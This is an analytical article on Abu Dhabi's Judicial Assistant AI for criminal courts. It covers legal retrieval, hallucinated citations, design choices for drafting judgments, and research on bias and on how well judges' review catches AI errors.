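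Even when the right article is in the list, the model must choose it over similar ones. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested this with 1,159 multiple-choice questions, each offering one article the court had cited and three it had not. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 90% correctly when the wrong options were picked at random from the same statute. The best score fell to 77%, by GPT-4.1, when the wrong options were the articles most similar to the right one. A model choosing from search results faces the harder version, because search engines are designed to return similar articles.

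They also gave models the facts of 1,329 cases and asked for a verdict. Adding the articles the court had cited raised GPT-4o's share of fully correct verdicts from 39% to 46%, but several smaller models did worse with the articles than without them. These models are all old by late-2026 standards, and current ones would probably score much higher. But a court that hosts its own model may well use a small one, so the trouble small models had with long legal text is still relevant.

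### What counts as the law in Abu Dhabi

Statutes are the main source of law in Abu Dhabi, so finding the right article matters most. When no statute covers an issue, judges may turn to Sharia or general principles, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2025*, a guide for companies. Sharia and general principles are much harder than statutes to store as short numbered passages.

Earlier rulings don't usually bind judges, but a federal commission can settle questions on which the country's courts disagree. Its decisions bind all courts outside the financial free zones, including Abu Dhabi's (Randeniya, Hashim and Fernando, 2024, *Unification of Federal and Local Judicial Principles*). A search system should rank these decisions above ordinary rulings, even those that resemble the case more closely, so each document needs a label for its authority as well as its dates.

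Abu Dhabi's Court of Cassation also has a formal procedure for overturning its own precedents. Since a reform in 2018, a panel that wants to depart from a precedent must refer the question to a larger panel of nine judges. One of these larger panels deals only with criminal matters. At least six of the nine judges must agree, according to *Legal Reforms in Abu Dhabi* (Laubach and Al Oraibi El Zein, 2018). The court follows the same procedure when its earlier judgments contradict each other. A collection of past rulings will therefore contain some that the court has since overturned, and the text of those rulings will not show this.

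It also matters which emirate a ruling comes from. In December 2025, the Abu Dhabi court decided that it cannot hear appeals against certain decisions on enforcing foreign judgments. The Ras Al Khaimah court had allowed such appeals, and Dubai's highest court had taken a position that conflicts with Abu Dhabi's, the law firm Al Tamimi reported. All three were interpreting federal law on civil procedure. A nationwide search could therefore find a genuine, recent and relevant ruling that is wrong for Abu Dhabi. This example is from civil law, but the emirates' courts also apply the same federal criminal statutes.

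A criminal precedent can go out of date quickly. Writing a cheque without enough money in the account is no longer a crime in the UAE, though closing the account before the recipient cashes the cheque was still an offence in early 2024, punishable by up to two years in prison. The collection probably contains many old convictions for bounced cheques, with facts almost identical to a new case. A similarity search would rank them highly, and the model could recommend convicting someone for something that is no longer a crime.

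The most serious version of this mistake has a legal remedy. Randeniya and colleagues report that the highest courts can now reverse their own final criminal judgments if these relied on a repealed law and the correct law would have changed the result. But the reversal may come only after the defendant has served part of a sentence.

Outsiders may find it hard to check the rulings a draft cites. Only judgments of the courts of cassation are officially reported, and even these can be reported haphazardly, according to Al Tamimi's *UAE*, a note on freezing assets. ADJD runs the courts and presumably has all their judgments, so its software could search far more rulings than a defence lawyer can. If a draft cites an unpublished ruling, the lawyer would need a copy from the court to check that it exists and what the judges decided.

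### Invented and misused citations

The best-known error in legal AI is the invented ruling. Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for US legal documents and checked over 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Later models may do better, but the rate hasn't fallen steadily enough to assume they will.

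Retrieval should greatly reduce this kind of error, since the software can give the model real rulings and look up each citation afterwards. It does less to prevent other errors. The standard evidence is a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025 and now mainly of historical interest, which tested commercial research tools that used retrieval, including products from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. The tools hallucinated on 17–33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), although their makers had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. These rates can't be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, because the Stanford team also counted wrong answers and real sources that did not support the answer.

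A later test by an evaluation company, *Vals AI's VLAIR (2025)*, was more favourable. The company put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The products scored 78–81% for accuracy. On a combined score that also covered the quality of sources and presentation, they got 74–78%, while practising lawyers working without generative AI got 69%.

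That result is encouraging, with some reservations. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and some that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to take part. The questions specified which jurisdiction to search, which removes a common source of error. Even so, average scores fell by 14 points when a question involved more than one jurisdiction. No questions covered Arabic law. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, so current products are probably better.

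A real ruling that does not support the claim it is cited for is harder to spot than an invented one. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender described asking research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. A tool might answer that the state's courts are divided and that one of them accepts the defence under certain conditions, and cite a real case that contains nothing of the kind.

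Statutes can mislead in the same way. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a US federal case against a government department and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model could answer yes and cite a real rule that gives 30 days. But that limit applies to disputes between private parties, and the rule's next paragraph gives 60 days when the government is involved. Checking that the rule exists, or even that it concerns appeal deadlines, would not catch the error.

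Such errors are common. Demir reports that by October 2026, a public database run by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. The database includes only errors that someone noticed, so it probably undercounts this type of error the most.

The danger is greatest when the search has missed the right authority. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from US judgments in which a court cites a case and states what that case decided. The model had to pick the correct statement from a list, but in 1,670 of the passages Demir had replaced it with a similar statement from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models still picked a wrong statement in those passages, at rates from 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini). Claude Haiku 5.5,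 a recent model, was wrong 81% of the time. Most were small or cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well make this mistake less often. The result still matters because a busy court has good reason to use cheap, fast models.

A second model can reduce these errors. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a different kind of model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose the same one. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items. But it also raised the share of items sent to a person for review even though the right answer was available, from 3% to 12.7%. In a court, a judge or an assistant would do these extra reviews, which would use up some of the time the software saves.

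AI can also check citations after the draft is finished. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real US briefs and added false case summaries written by language models. Of the 4,499 citations in the test, 1,107 were faulty. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84% of the errors, including 83% of the misrepresented rulings but only 53% of the wrong page references. Judging by its overall scores, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Liu's team found that limited access to legal databases made the checker less effective. ADJD would have an easier job in that respect, because it can compare every article number and ruling with its own records.

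## How a recommendation becomes a draft judgment

Once the software has the facts and the relevant articles of law, it has to apply the law to the facts, propose an outcome and write the reasons. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a "simulated judgment", in which a language model helps to write the court's opinion while the judge remains in control of the decision and responsible for it.

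ADJD has not explained how its Judicial Assistant produces a recommendation. It could follow fixed rules, predict the outcome from past cases, or use a language model to reason from the case file. These methods can produce different recommendations in the same case.

### Rules, predictions and language models

In a system of fixed rules, lawyers and programmers try to follow the written law exactly by turning it into conditions, such as "if the offence is on this list and the victim has signed, end the case". The system is consistent, because two files with the same entries always get the same answer, and easy to audit, because anyone can read the conditions. But if the programmers forgot an exception, the system repeats the mistake in every case where the exception should apply. It also can't take account of facts that there is no field to record.

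A predictive system learns from past judgments. Each old case $i$ becomes a set of features $x_i$, such as the charge, the injury and any previous convictions, together with the outcome $y_i$. Training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

$$L=-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to what the court actually decided. The sum grows when that probability is low. Nothing in the formula measures whether the court was right, so consistency means agreement with earlier judges. (ADJD's sentencing system of 2018 also learned from past cases, but it predicted what defendants would do, not what judges would decide.)

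The designers of a predictive system also have to choose its size. *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, a newsletter essay about a model that imitates the US Supreme Court, explains that a bigger model matches the cases it learned from more closely but may do worse on cases it has not seen. This is a problem for a court with only a few hundred past cases of a given type.

A language model reads the file and the retrieved law and writes an analysis. Its developers first train it to predict text, then to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Neither stage trains it directly to reach correct judgments under UAE law. Consistent answers are also hard to guarantee. When researchers reworded the same legal question 2,000 times, ChatGPT's answers varied. A court can standardize its instructions to the model but not the wording of police reports, so two files that differ only in style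 might still get different recommendations.

Designers can combine these methods, so even if a language model writes the Judicial Assistant's drafts, the recommendation could still come from any of the three.

### A minor assault, from file to draft

In this invented case, Sami punches Omar once during an argument in a car park in Abu Dhabi. Prosecutors charge Sami with assault. Before the hearing, Omar signs a statement that he has settled the matter and doesn't want the case to continue. The software extracts these facts:

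| Fact | Entry | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | One punch to the face, which Sami admits | Defendant's statement |
| Injury | Bruising; Omar unfit for work for two days | Medical report |
| Charge | Assault, Article 390 of the penal code | Prosecution's referral |
| Settlement | Omar's signature, given before a notary | Notarised document |
| Conditions or time limit | None | Notarised document |
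| Stage | Criminal court, no judgment yet | Court record |

The medical report determines the possible penalty. Khaleej Times, citing the Public Prosecution, reports that an assault brings jail and a fine if it leaves the victim ill or unable to work for more than 20 days. A less serious assault carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 dirhams.

Waiver is probably the wrong legal rule here, although in everyday language Omar has waived his complaint. The UAE Government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (38) of 2022 Promulgating the Criminal Procedures Law* (2022) allows waiver for crimes that prosecutors can pursue only if the victim complains. Its list of these crimes covers insults and theft within a family, among others, but not assault. Article 349 instead includes assault among the offences that the two sides can settle by conciliation. Al Tamimi's *Implementing Amicable Justice*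 explains that the 2022 law's settlement procedures were mainly meant to reduce the number of cases before the criminal courts.

For a conciliation to count, the victim must agree before a prosecutor or the court, or sign a notarised document. The agreement can't carry a condition or a time limit. The court then records it in the transcript of the hearing, and the criminal case ends. A rule-based system could apply the test like this:

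*End the case if the offence is on the conciliation list AND the victim has signed AND the signing took place before a prosecutor, court or notary AND the agreement has no condition or time limit.*

Omar's agreement meets every condition, so the recommendation is to end the case by conciliation, without a conviction or an acquittal. The draft might read:

> The prosecution charged the defendant with assault under Article 390 of the Crimes and Penalties Law. The victim was unfit for work for two days. Article 349 of the Criminal Procedures Law permits conciliation for this offence. The victim signed a notarised conciliation without condition or time limit, and the court has entered it in the transcript. Conciliation ends the criminal action under Article 357, so the court rules that the action has ended. The victim keeps his right to claim compensation in the civil courts.

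All three designs should be able to handle this case. A template could produce the draft, much as ADJD planned in 2022 for cases that end by conciliation or waiver.

It is easy to confuse conciliation with waiver, though. HHS Lawyers, a law firm, calls minor assault "waivable" but cites the articles on conciliation. The UAE Government's *criminal cases* page says that a case lapses if the victim withdraws the complaint, a broader rule than the statute's. The mistake would hardly matter in Omar's case, which ends either way. But a model that learned the broader rule might also end a case of theft between friends. In *UAE legal Q&As*, Elhais advises that a victim's waiver can't close such a case.

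### The same case with a doubtful agreement

Now suppose that the notarised document is the same, but Sami is Omar's supervisor. The file also contains a message that Omar sent to his brother the night before he signed, saying Sami had told him he would lose his job if he refused.

The articles on conciliation don't expressly require the court to ask whether the victim agreed freely. But a signature given under threat is hardly an agreement, and the threat may itself be a crime. The UAE Government's *Federal Law by Decree of 2021 Promulgating the Crimes and Penalties Law* (2021) sets a prison term of up to seven years for threatening to commit a felony against someone unless they comply with a demand, and milder threats can bring up to a year. A criminal court that suspects another offence connected with the charge can refer the matter to the prosecution for investigation.

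The sensible recommendation is therefore to wait and to question Omar without Sami in the room. The court should question him early, because neither side can withdraw from a conciliation agreement once a prosecutor has approved it.

The rule-based system misses the problem and recommends ending the case, because every entry in the table is unchanged. Its designers could add a field for signs of pressure, but somebody would then have to do the difficult part of reading the file and filling in the field.

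The predictive system probably misses the pressure too. Suppose it learned from 1,000 old cases with a signed settlement. In 30 of them someone had pressured the victim, and the judges noticed this in 10 and refused to end the case. The other 990 cases ended. A model that can't detect pressure would give Omar's case a 99% chance of ending. Even a model that detected pressure perfectly would put the chance at 20 in 30, or 67%, and would still recommend ending the case, because it would treat the 20 cases in which the judges missed the pressure as correctly decided.

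A language model has the best chance of finding the threat because it can connect the message with the signature without a special field. To do so, it must receive the part of the file that contains the message, and its instructions must allow it to look beyond the formal requirements. No design can find the threat if Omar told nobody about it.

For routine cases like this, a combination looks better than any single design. Fixed rules could check the offence and the formalities, and a language model could search the file for reasons not to apply the rules. If it found one, the judge would get a warning instead of a finished draft.

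### Writing the reasons

A language model can make a weak decision look well reasoned. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. People outside the field could mistake the best models' drafts, notably GPT-4.1's, for professional rulings, but the examiners found them less precise than a competent human candidate's, even on routine questions of statutory interpretation. When another language model marked the answers, its grades differed substantially from the examiners', so a court can't safely rely on a second model to check drafts without testing that model too. GPT-4.1 is now old, and current models would very likely do better, though their weak drafts may also be harder to recognise.

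The reasons in a draft may also not be what produced the recommendation. In a predictive system they can't be, because the prediction comes from statistical patterns and a separate program has to write the legal argument afterwards. With a language model it is harder to tell. Eric Posner, a law professor, said in a lecture in April 2026 that a model's stated reasons may not be the motives for its decision, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

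Testers can partly check this by removing the fact the draft treats as decisive. If the software still recommended ending Sami's case after they deleted Omar's signature, the conciliation was not the real basis for the recommendation.

Researchers can also vary the quality of the arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models of differing ability act as advocates and 20 model set-ups act as judges. Every judge receives the same prompts, so differences between their decisions come from the judges. A similar test would suit Abu Dhabi, where prosecutors have the Judicial Assistant but defence lawyers are not among its listed users. Defendants would have good reason to complain if a better-written prosecution memo changed the recommendation when the facts stayed the same.

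### Experiments with models as judges

In *Judge AI*, the best-known experiment comparing a model with real judges, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy didn't, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the earlier experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried different prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They called GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, meaning one who applies the legal rules and disregards other considerations.

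Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a passenger is injured in a car accident while a friend is driving. The judges had to decide which place's law applied. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule gives a definite answer, such as the law of the place where the accident happened. A standard requires judgement, for example about which place has the closest connection to the case.

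In the experiment, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The human judges' decisions were inconsistent, and some contained errors of fact or law. But the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error. When the law is a standard rather than a fixed rule, a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using the discretion it allows.

Other researchers have found that changing a model's instructions can push it to the opposite extreme. Their six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. The humans balanced the two. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. These models are well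 behind the best of late 2026, but the results suggest that one line in a prompt may not be enough to produce good judgement.

According to a Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the results show either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. The better reading depends on the task. A machine's formalism is an advantage when the court checks whether assault is on the conciliation list, because sympathy should play no part in that check. It would be unfair for a judge to end Sami's case but refuse to end an identical one because the defendant was unpleasant.

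Sentencing is different because the court has to weigh factors for which the law gives no formula. If Omar had refused to settle, he could have been sentenced to up to a year in prison. UAE criminal procedure also lets a court replace a prison term of up to two years with electronic monitoring. The court may consider whether the defendant's age and circumstances suggest that he won't reoffend, and whether he has a fixed home, a stable job or a place in education. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He was comparing AI to law students, who also tend to apply the law rigidly.

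Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judges, not try to reproduce everything they do. ADJD describes its platform in similar terms. But recommending a sentence is already an attempt to exercise discretion, even if the judge can reject the recommendation.

Vague words in a statute also leave room for choice. Some judges and scholars hope that language models can supply objective evidence of what ordinary people take a legal text to mean. Pruss and Allen reject this hope in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Figures in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also give some reason for caution. On questions of ordinary meaning, the answers of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, while a typical individual differed from it by 21 to 23 points. The models were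 therefore about as close to the average answer as one person picked at random.

### Closeness to the average sentence

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) is closer to the work of Abu Dhabi's criminal courts. The researchers asked GPT, Gemini and Claude to sentence the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and compared their sentences with those of 123 retired judges. They tried prompts with and without examples, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and all the models were closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves were.

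Less variation is a benefit, since a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. The claim that the models were more accurate is weaker. Suppose five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime. The average is 6 years, and the judges are on average 2.4 years away from it. A program that always outputs 5 years, without reading the file, is only one year away, so it would count as more accurate than the judges.

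The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that models closer to the judges' average are closer to any plausible sentence. This doesn't follow if the judges as a group are too lenient or too harsh. If the right sentence in the invented case were 9 years, the program would be off by 4 years and the judges by an average of 3.4. Two cases are also too few to show whether a model gives suitably different sentences for different crimes.

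### Repeating the past

Agreement with past judgments is a weak test of quality for the same reason. If judges decided 90 of 100 old cases correctly, a system that copied all their decisions, including the mistakes, would score 100% for agreement, while one that decided every case correctly would score 90%. To measure correctness, ADJD would need experienced judges to decide a sample of cases afresh, without seeing the software's answer or the original judgment. It could also look at how appeal courts dealt with the old decisions.

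Some patterns in past decisions have nothing to do with the law. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study of parole hearings in which the share of favourable rulings fell during each session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. Critics of that study have pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last. A predictive system could learn either pattern and, for example, predict that a prisoner will be refused parole because he has no lawyer.

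When the law changes, sentences that follow past judgments can become illegal. On 8 October 2026, ten days after the Judicial Assistant began operating, Al Bayan reported a federal decree that set new penalties for murder cases in which the victim's heirs give up their right to have the killer executed. The court must now impose 15 to 20 years in prison. A legal consultant told Al Bayan that the earlier range was 7 to 15 years. A system trained on the old judgments would recommend sentences below the new minimum. The decree also decriminalised attempted suicide, so past convictions for it are no longer a guide. A programmer could make both changes to a rule-based system in an afternoon.

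Unequal treatment is harder to remove. Suppose courts had fined citizens 1,000 dirhams and foreign labourers 2,000 for the same punch. The most accurate prediction for the next labourer is 2,000, so an accurate system would repeat the discrimination. Deleting nationality from the data helps little if the defendant's employer, address or language reveals it. Even a neutral legal condition can lead to unequal treatment. If courts have often refused electronic monitoring to men in shared workers' housing because they lacked a fixed home, the software could learn to treat the address as a reason to refuse.

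A language model can be biased by the human-written text it learned from, even if that text included no Abu Dhabi judgments. Language is a particular concern in the UAE, where most residents are foreigners. Criminal proceedings take place in Arabic, so the statement of a defendant who speaks only Urdu or Malayalam normally reaches the file in translation. If the translation is short or clumsy, the model may treat the defendant as evasive.

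ADJD can test for bias without much effort. Testers would take a closed case, change only the defendant's name and nationality, and run it again. They would do the same with the defendant's sex, and in a separate test compare a fluent translation of a statement with a clumsy one. Any consistent difference in the recommended outcome or sentence over several hundred files would be evidence of bias, whichever design produced it.

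## Whether a judge's review catches the machine's errors

A wrong recommendation does no harm if the judge or prosecutor notices the mistake and rejects it. ADJD's case for the Judicial Assistant, as Aletihad reported it in September, depends on this review, because a person makes the final decision. Emarat Al Youm reported the same day that the platform would guarantee the highest degree of accuracy, speed and consistency. Accuracy and speed are hard to guarantee together because careful checking takes time.

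The software can influence judges' decisions even if the law lets them sign, change or discard its drafts. A judge could have full authority over 1,000 cases and still decide 100 of them differently than they would have without the software.

Influence on judges isn't a fault in itself, because ADJD would have little reason to produce recommendations that never changed a decision. A judge's review works as a safeguard if the judge can tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones.

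### How a review goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In the invented assault case, the draft judgment ends the prosecution because Omar signed a notarised settlement. The judge finds the settlement in the file and signs the draft. Everything in the draft is true, but the judge never reads the message in which Omar tells his brother about Sami's threat. Without a draft, the judge would have had to read the file to write the judgment, and might have found the message.

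Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees, even on someone who goes on to think about the case. Experiments have found it in professional judges, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). In one experiment they cite, legal professionals threw dice before choosing a sentence, and those who threw a high number chose longer sentences. Another study they cite, closer to Abu Dhabi's situation, looked at cases in which people had miscalculated the sentence that advisory guidelines recommended. It found signs that judges' sentences moved with the mistaken figures.

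A whole draft may anchor a judge more strongly than a number does. Martin (2026) argues that an AI draft is especially tempting because it looks just like a lawyer's work, and that lawyers did their most important thinking in front of the blank page. Martin's column, *The AI Law Professor*, appears on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. The argument is opinion and not measurement, but it is plausible, because a judge who tries to write down the reasons for a conviction sometimes discovers that they don't justify it.

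Time pressure probably makes both problems worse. Research on automation bias has found that how people respond to automated advice depends partly on their workload. A judge with 20 drafts to sign in a morning will look hardest at the ones that seem odd, and may miss errors in a language model's drafts because they rarely do.

A judge's review can also add an error when the judge rejects a correct recommendation. Some judges distrust software on principle, and others give too much weight to a detail they noticed themselves.

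### Counting the errors that remain

Let $N$ be the number of drafts and $e$ the share of them that are wrong. Judges catch and correct a share $d$ of the wrong drafts, and spoil a share $f$ of the right ones. The number of wrong decisions after review is:

$$R = N \times e \times (1-d) + N \times (1-e) \times f$$

The first part counts the errors that judges miss, and the second part counts the errors that they add. Suppose there are 1,000 drafts, 5% of them are wrong, judges catch 70% of the wrong ones and they spoil 1% of the right ones. The software then produces 50 wrong drafts, of which the judges miss 15. They also spoil 9.5 of the 950 right drafts on average, so 24.5 wrong decisions remain. The total depends heavily on $d$:

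| Share of wrong drafts caught | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50 | 9.5 | 59.5 |
| 30% | 35 | 9.5 | 44.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 9.5 | 34.5 |
| 70% | 15 | 9.5 | 24.5 |
| 90% | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |

These figures are invented, as are the error rates below for judges working alone. If judges without AI got 3% of the same cases wrong, they would make 30 errors. Judges using the software would make fewer only if they caught more than 59% of its wrong drafts. If judges without AI got 2% wrong, that threshold would rise to 79%.

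Review can even leave more errors than signing every draft unread. With these figures, judges who caught fewer than 19% of the wrong drafts would add more errors than they removed. This gets more likely as the software improves. If only 1% of 1,000 drafts are wrong, judges who catch 7 of the 10 and spoil 1% of the other 990 leave 12.9 errors, more than the 10 the software made. People who have just read 99 sound drafts are also likely to read the hundredth less closely.

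The formula counts all errors equally, although a wrong prison sentence is much worse than a wrong fine. It also doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong drafts contain an obvious mistake, such as a ruling that doesn't exist, and 30 leave out something important in the file. Judges might catch 19 of the obvious mistakes and 16 of the omissions. They would have caught 70% overall, but 14 of the 15 errors they missed would be omissions, like Omar's message.

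In Abu Dhabi a prosecutor may check the software's analysis before a judge does. If each caught 70% of the errors independently, 4.5 of the 50 would get past both. But people who see the same analysis tend to miss the same things. If the judge missed exactly what the prosecutor missed, 15 would get through.

### Judges who saw risk scores

The best experiments on judges and algorithmic advice concern risk scores rather than drafted text. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial they had run with the statistician Kosuke Imai in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release an arrested person on a signature alone or require cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they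 will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

The researchers had a recommendation for all 1,891 cases, including those in which the judge never saw it, so they could measure its influence. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and in 75.5% when it was visible. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

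The advice did not measurably improve the decisions. An error meant, for example, requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Nobody can observe what that person would have done, but random assignment let the researchers compare estimated error rates between the two groups. They found no significant difference, and no clear evidence that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

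Following every recommendation would probably have been worse, because the tool would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3, an open language model now well out of date, was also too harsh when given the same facts. These are interim results from one county, but they are a reason not to assume that a person and a machine together do better than the person alone.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a later trial in Utah. The trial resembles the Judicial Assistant's work in one respect, since the judges decided from a file without hearing the defendant or a lawyer. They were much stricter than the tool. When it recommended release, they still set cash bail in about 80% of cases where they hadn't seen the recommendation and about 72% where they had. Seeing the advice seems to have made them more lenient, but these raw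 figures can't show whether their decisions improved.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a field study by Stevenson and Doleac of what happened when judges in Virginia overrode a score at sentencing. The judges' departures from the score's advice were linked to the offender's age, marital status and job, and were generally lenient, but judges gave Black offenders longer sentences. The score's influence also faded over time, the opposite of what would be expected if judges were growing dependent on it.

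In another study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 62 bail judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address predicted little about their conduct. An override can therefore reflect knowledge or prejudice, and a court can't tell which by counting overrides.

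Sometimes the judge has information that the software lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined a sample of decisions from Harris County, Texas, that the recorded data could not explain. Every one was explained by an error in the data or a form, charges outside the county, or details that the judge had mentioned but nobody had entered as data. This is a good reason to keep a judge in charge, provided the judge reads more than the software's summary.

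Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. This is less reassuring about drafts than about scores, because a judge who receives a score still has to write the decision, while one who receives a draft can finish the case by signing it.

### Judges who used language models

The largest experiment with drafted text took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. They gave 1,197 judges a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. JudgeGPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searched about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. Judges could open footnotes in its answers to read the sources.

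Judges with the special training sent the chatbot about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who got the chatbot with the general course. Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had the chatbot and the training, the increase was 6.3%, or about 1,848 cases a year. Appeals per resolved case did not rise.

The increase is surprisingly large. If the other judges in those districts worked as before, each judge with the tool must have resolved almost a third more cases. The estimate is also based on one year of records for whole districts rather than individual judges, so the true gain may well be smaller.

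The researchers also tested writing quality by having a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the training. The model picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and special training, and 42% for those without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers read a sample without knowing which opinions were which. They agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

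None of these results shows how many of the chatbot's errors the judges caught. A fluent but wrong judgment could get a good mark for writing. Appeals are only an indirect sign of error, because a defendant who doesn't notice a mistake, or can't pay a lawyer, may not appeal. Higher courts have not yet had time to reverse many of the judgments.

Mehmood and colleagues had the chat logs of judges using the tool in Pakistan. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information about the law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge asked the tool to do a more substantial part of the work, such as assessing the right decision or producing the reasoning. Abu Dhabi's Judicial Assistant does this more substantial work routinely, so a smooth experience in Pakistan is weak evidence of how well judges will check its recommendations.

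Few judges in the United States use AI in this way. A December 2025 survey of 500 federal judges drew 112 replies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reported that 30% used AI for legal research, but only 1.8%, or two judges, used it to draft documents such as orders and judgments. The same share said they used it to "make decisions".

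Other experiments address different questions. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment with 206 law students that AI can make legal work more efficient, but the work may still contain the AI's mistakes. The experiments by Posner and Saran and in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* tested models without having a judge review their answers.

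### Designs that could help

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have the judge record a provisional decision, with a sentence or two of reasons, before the software shows its recommendation. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, works in roughly this order. He sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided the case, as Wu (2026) reports in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*. Comparing provisional and final decisions would also show how often judges changed their minds after seeing the recommendation. However, a busy judge may enter a guess just to see the recommendation.

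Another design puts the source beside each claim, as JudgeGPT's footnotes do for the law. This would make it much quicker to spot an invented ruling or a real one that the draft misuses. In a criminal case, each statement of fact would also need a link to the page of the file it came from. These sources wouldn't reveal what the draft leaves out, so the software could also list the documents in the file that it had not used, which in Omar's case would include the message to his brother.

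A court can also track how often judges reject or change recommendations. A low override rate could mean that the software is excellent or that the judges are inattentive. To learn more, the Wisconsin trial suggests hiding the software's recommendation from the judge in some cases and comparing how often judges agree with the visible and hidden ones. If they agreed with 90% of the visible recommendations and 70% of the hidden ones, seeing the recommendation would have raised agreement by about 20 percentage points. Court managers should not use override rates to grade individual judges, because judges who expect a penalty for disagreeing will disagree less.

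Other judges could decide a sample of cases again without AI, but judges often disagree even without software. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* matched similar cases and found that the same judge reached similar outcomes 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for different judges. A different result the second time is therefore weak evidence of an error. ADJD would have to check whether disagreement was more common in cases decided with AI than without it. The sample must also be large. If 24.5 decisions in 1,000 were wrong, 400 cases would contain about 10 errors, and the estimated error rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%.

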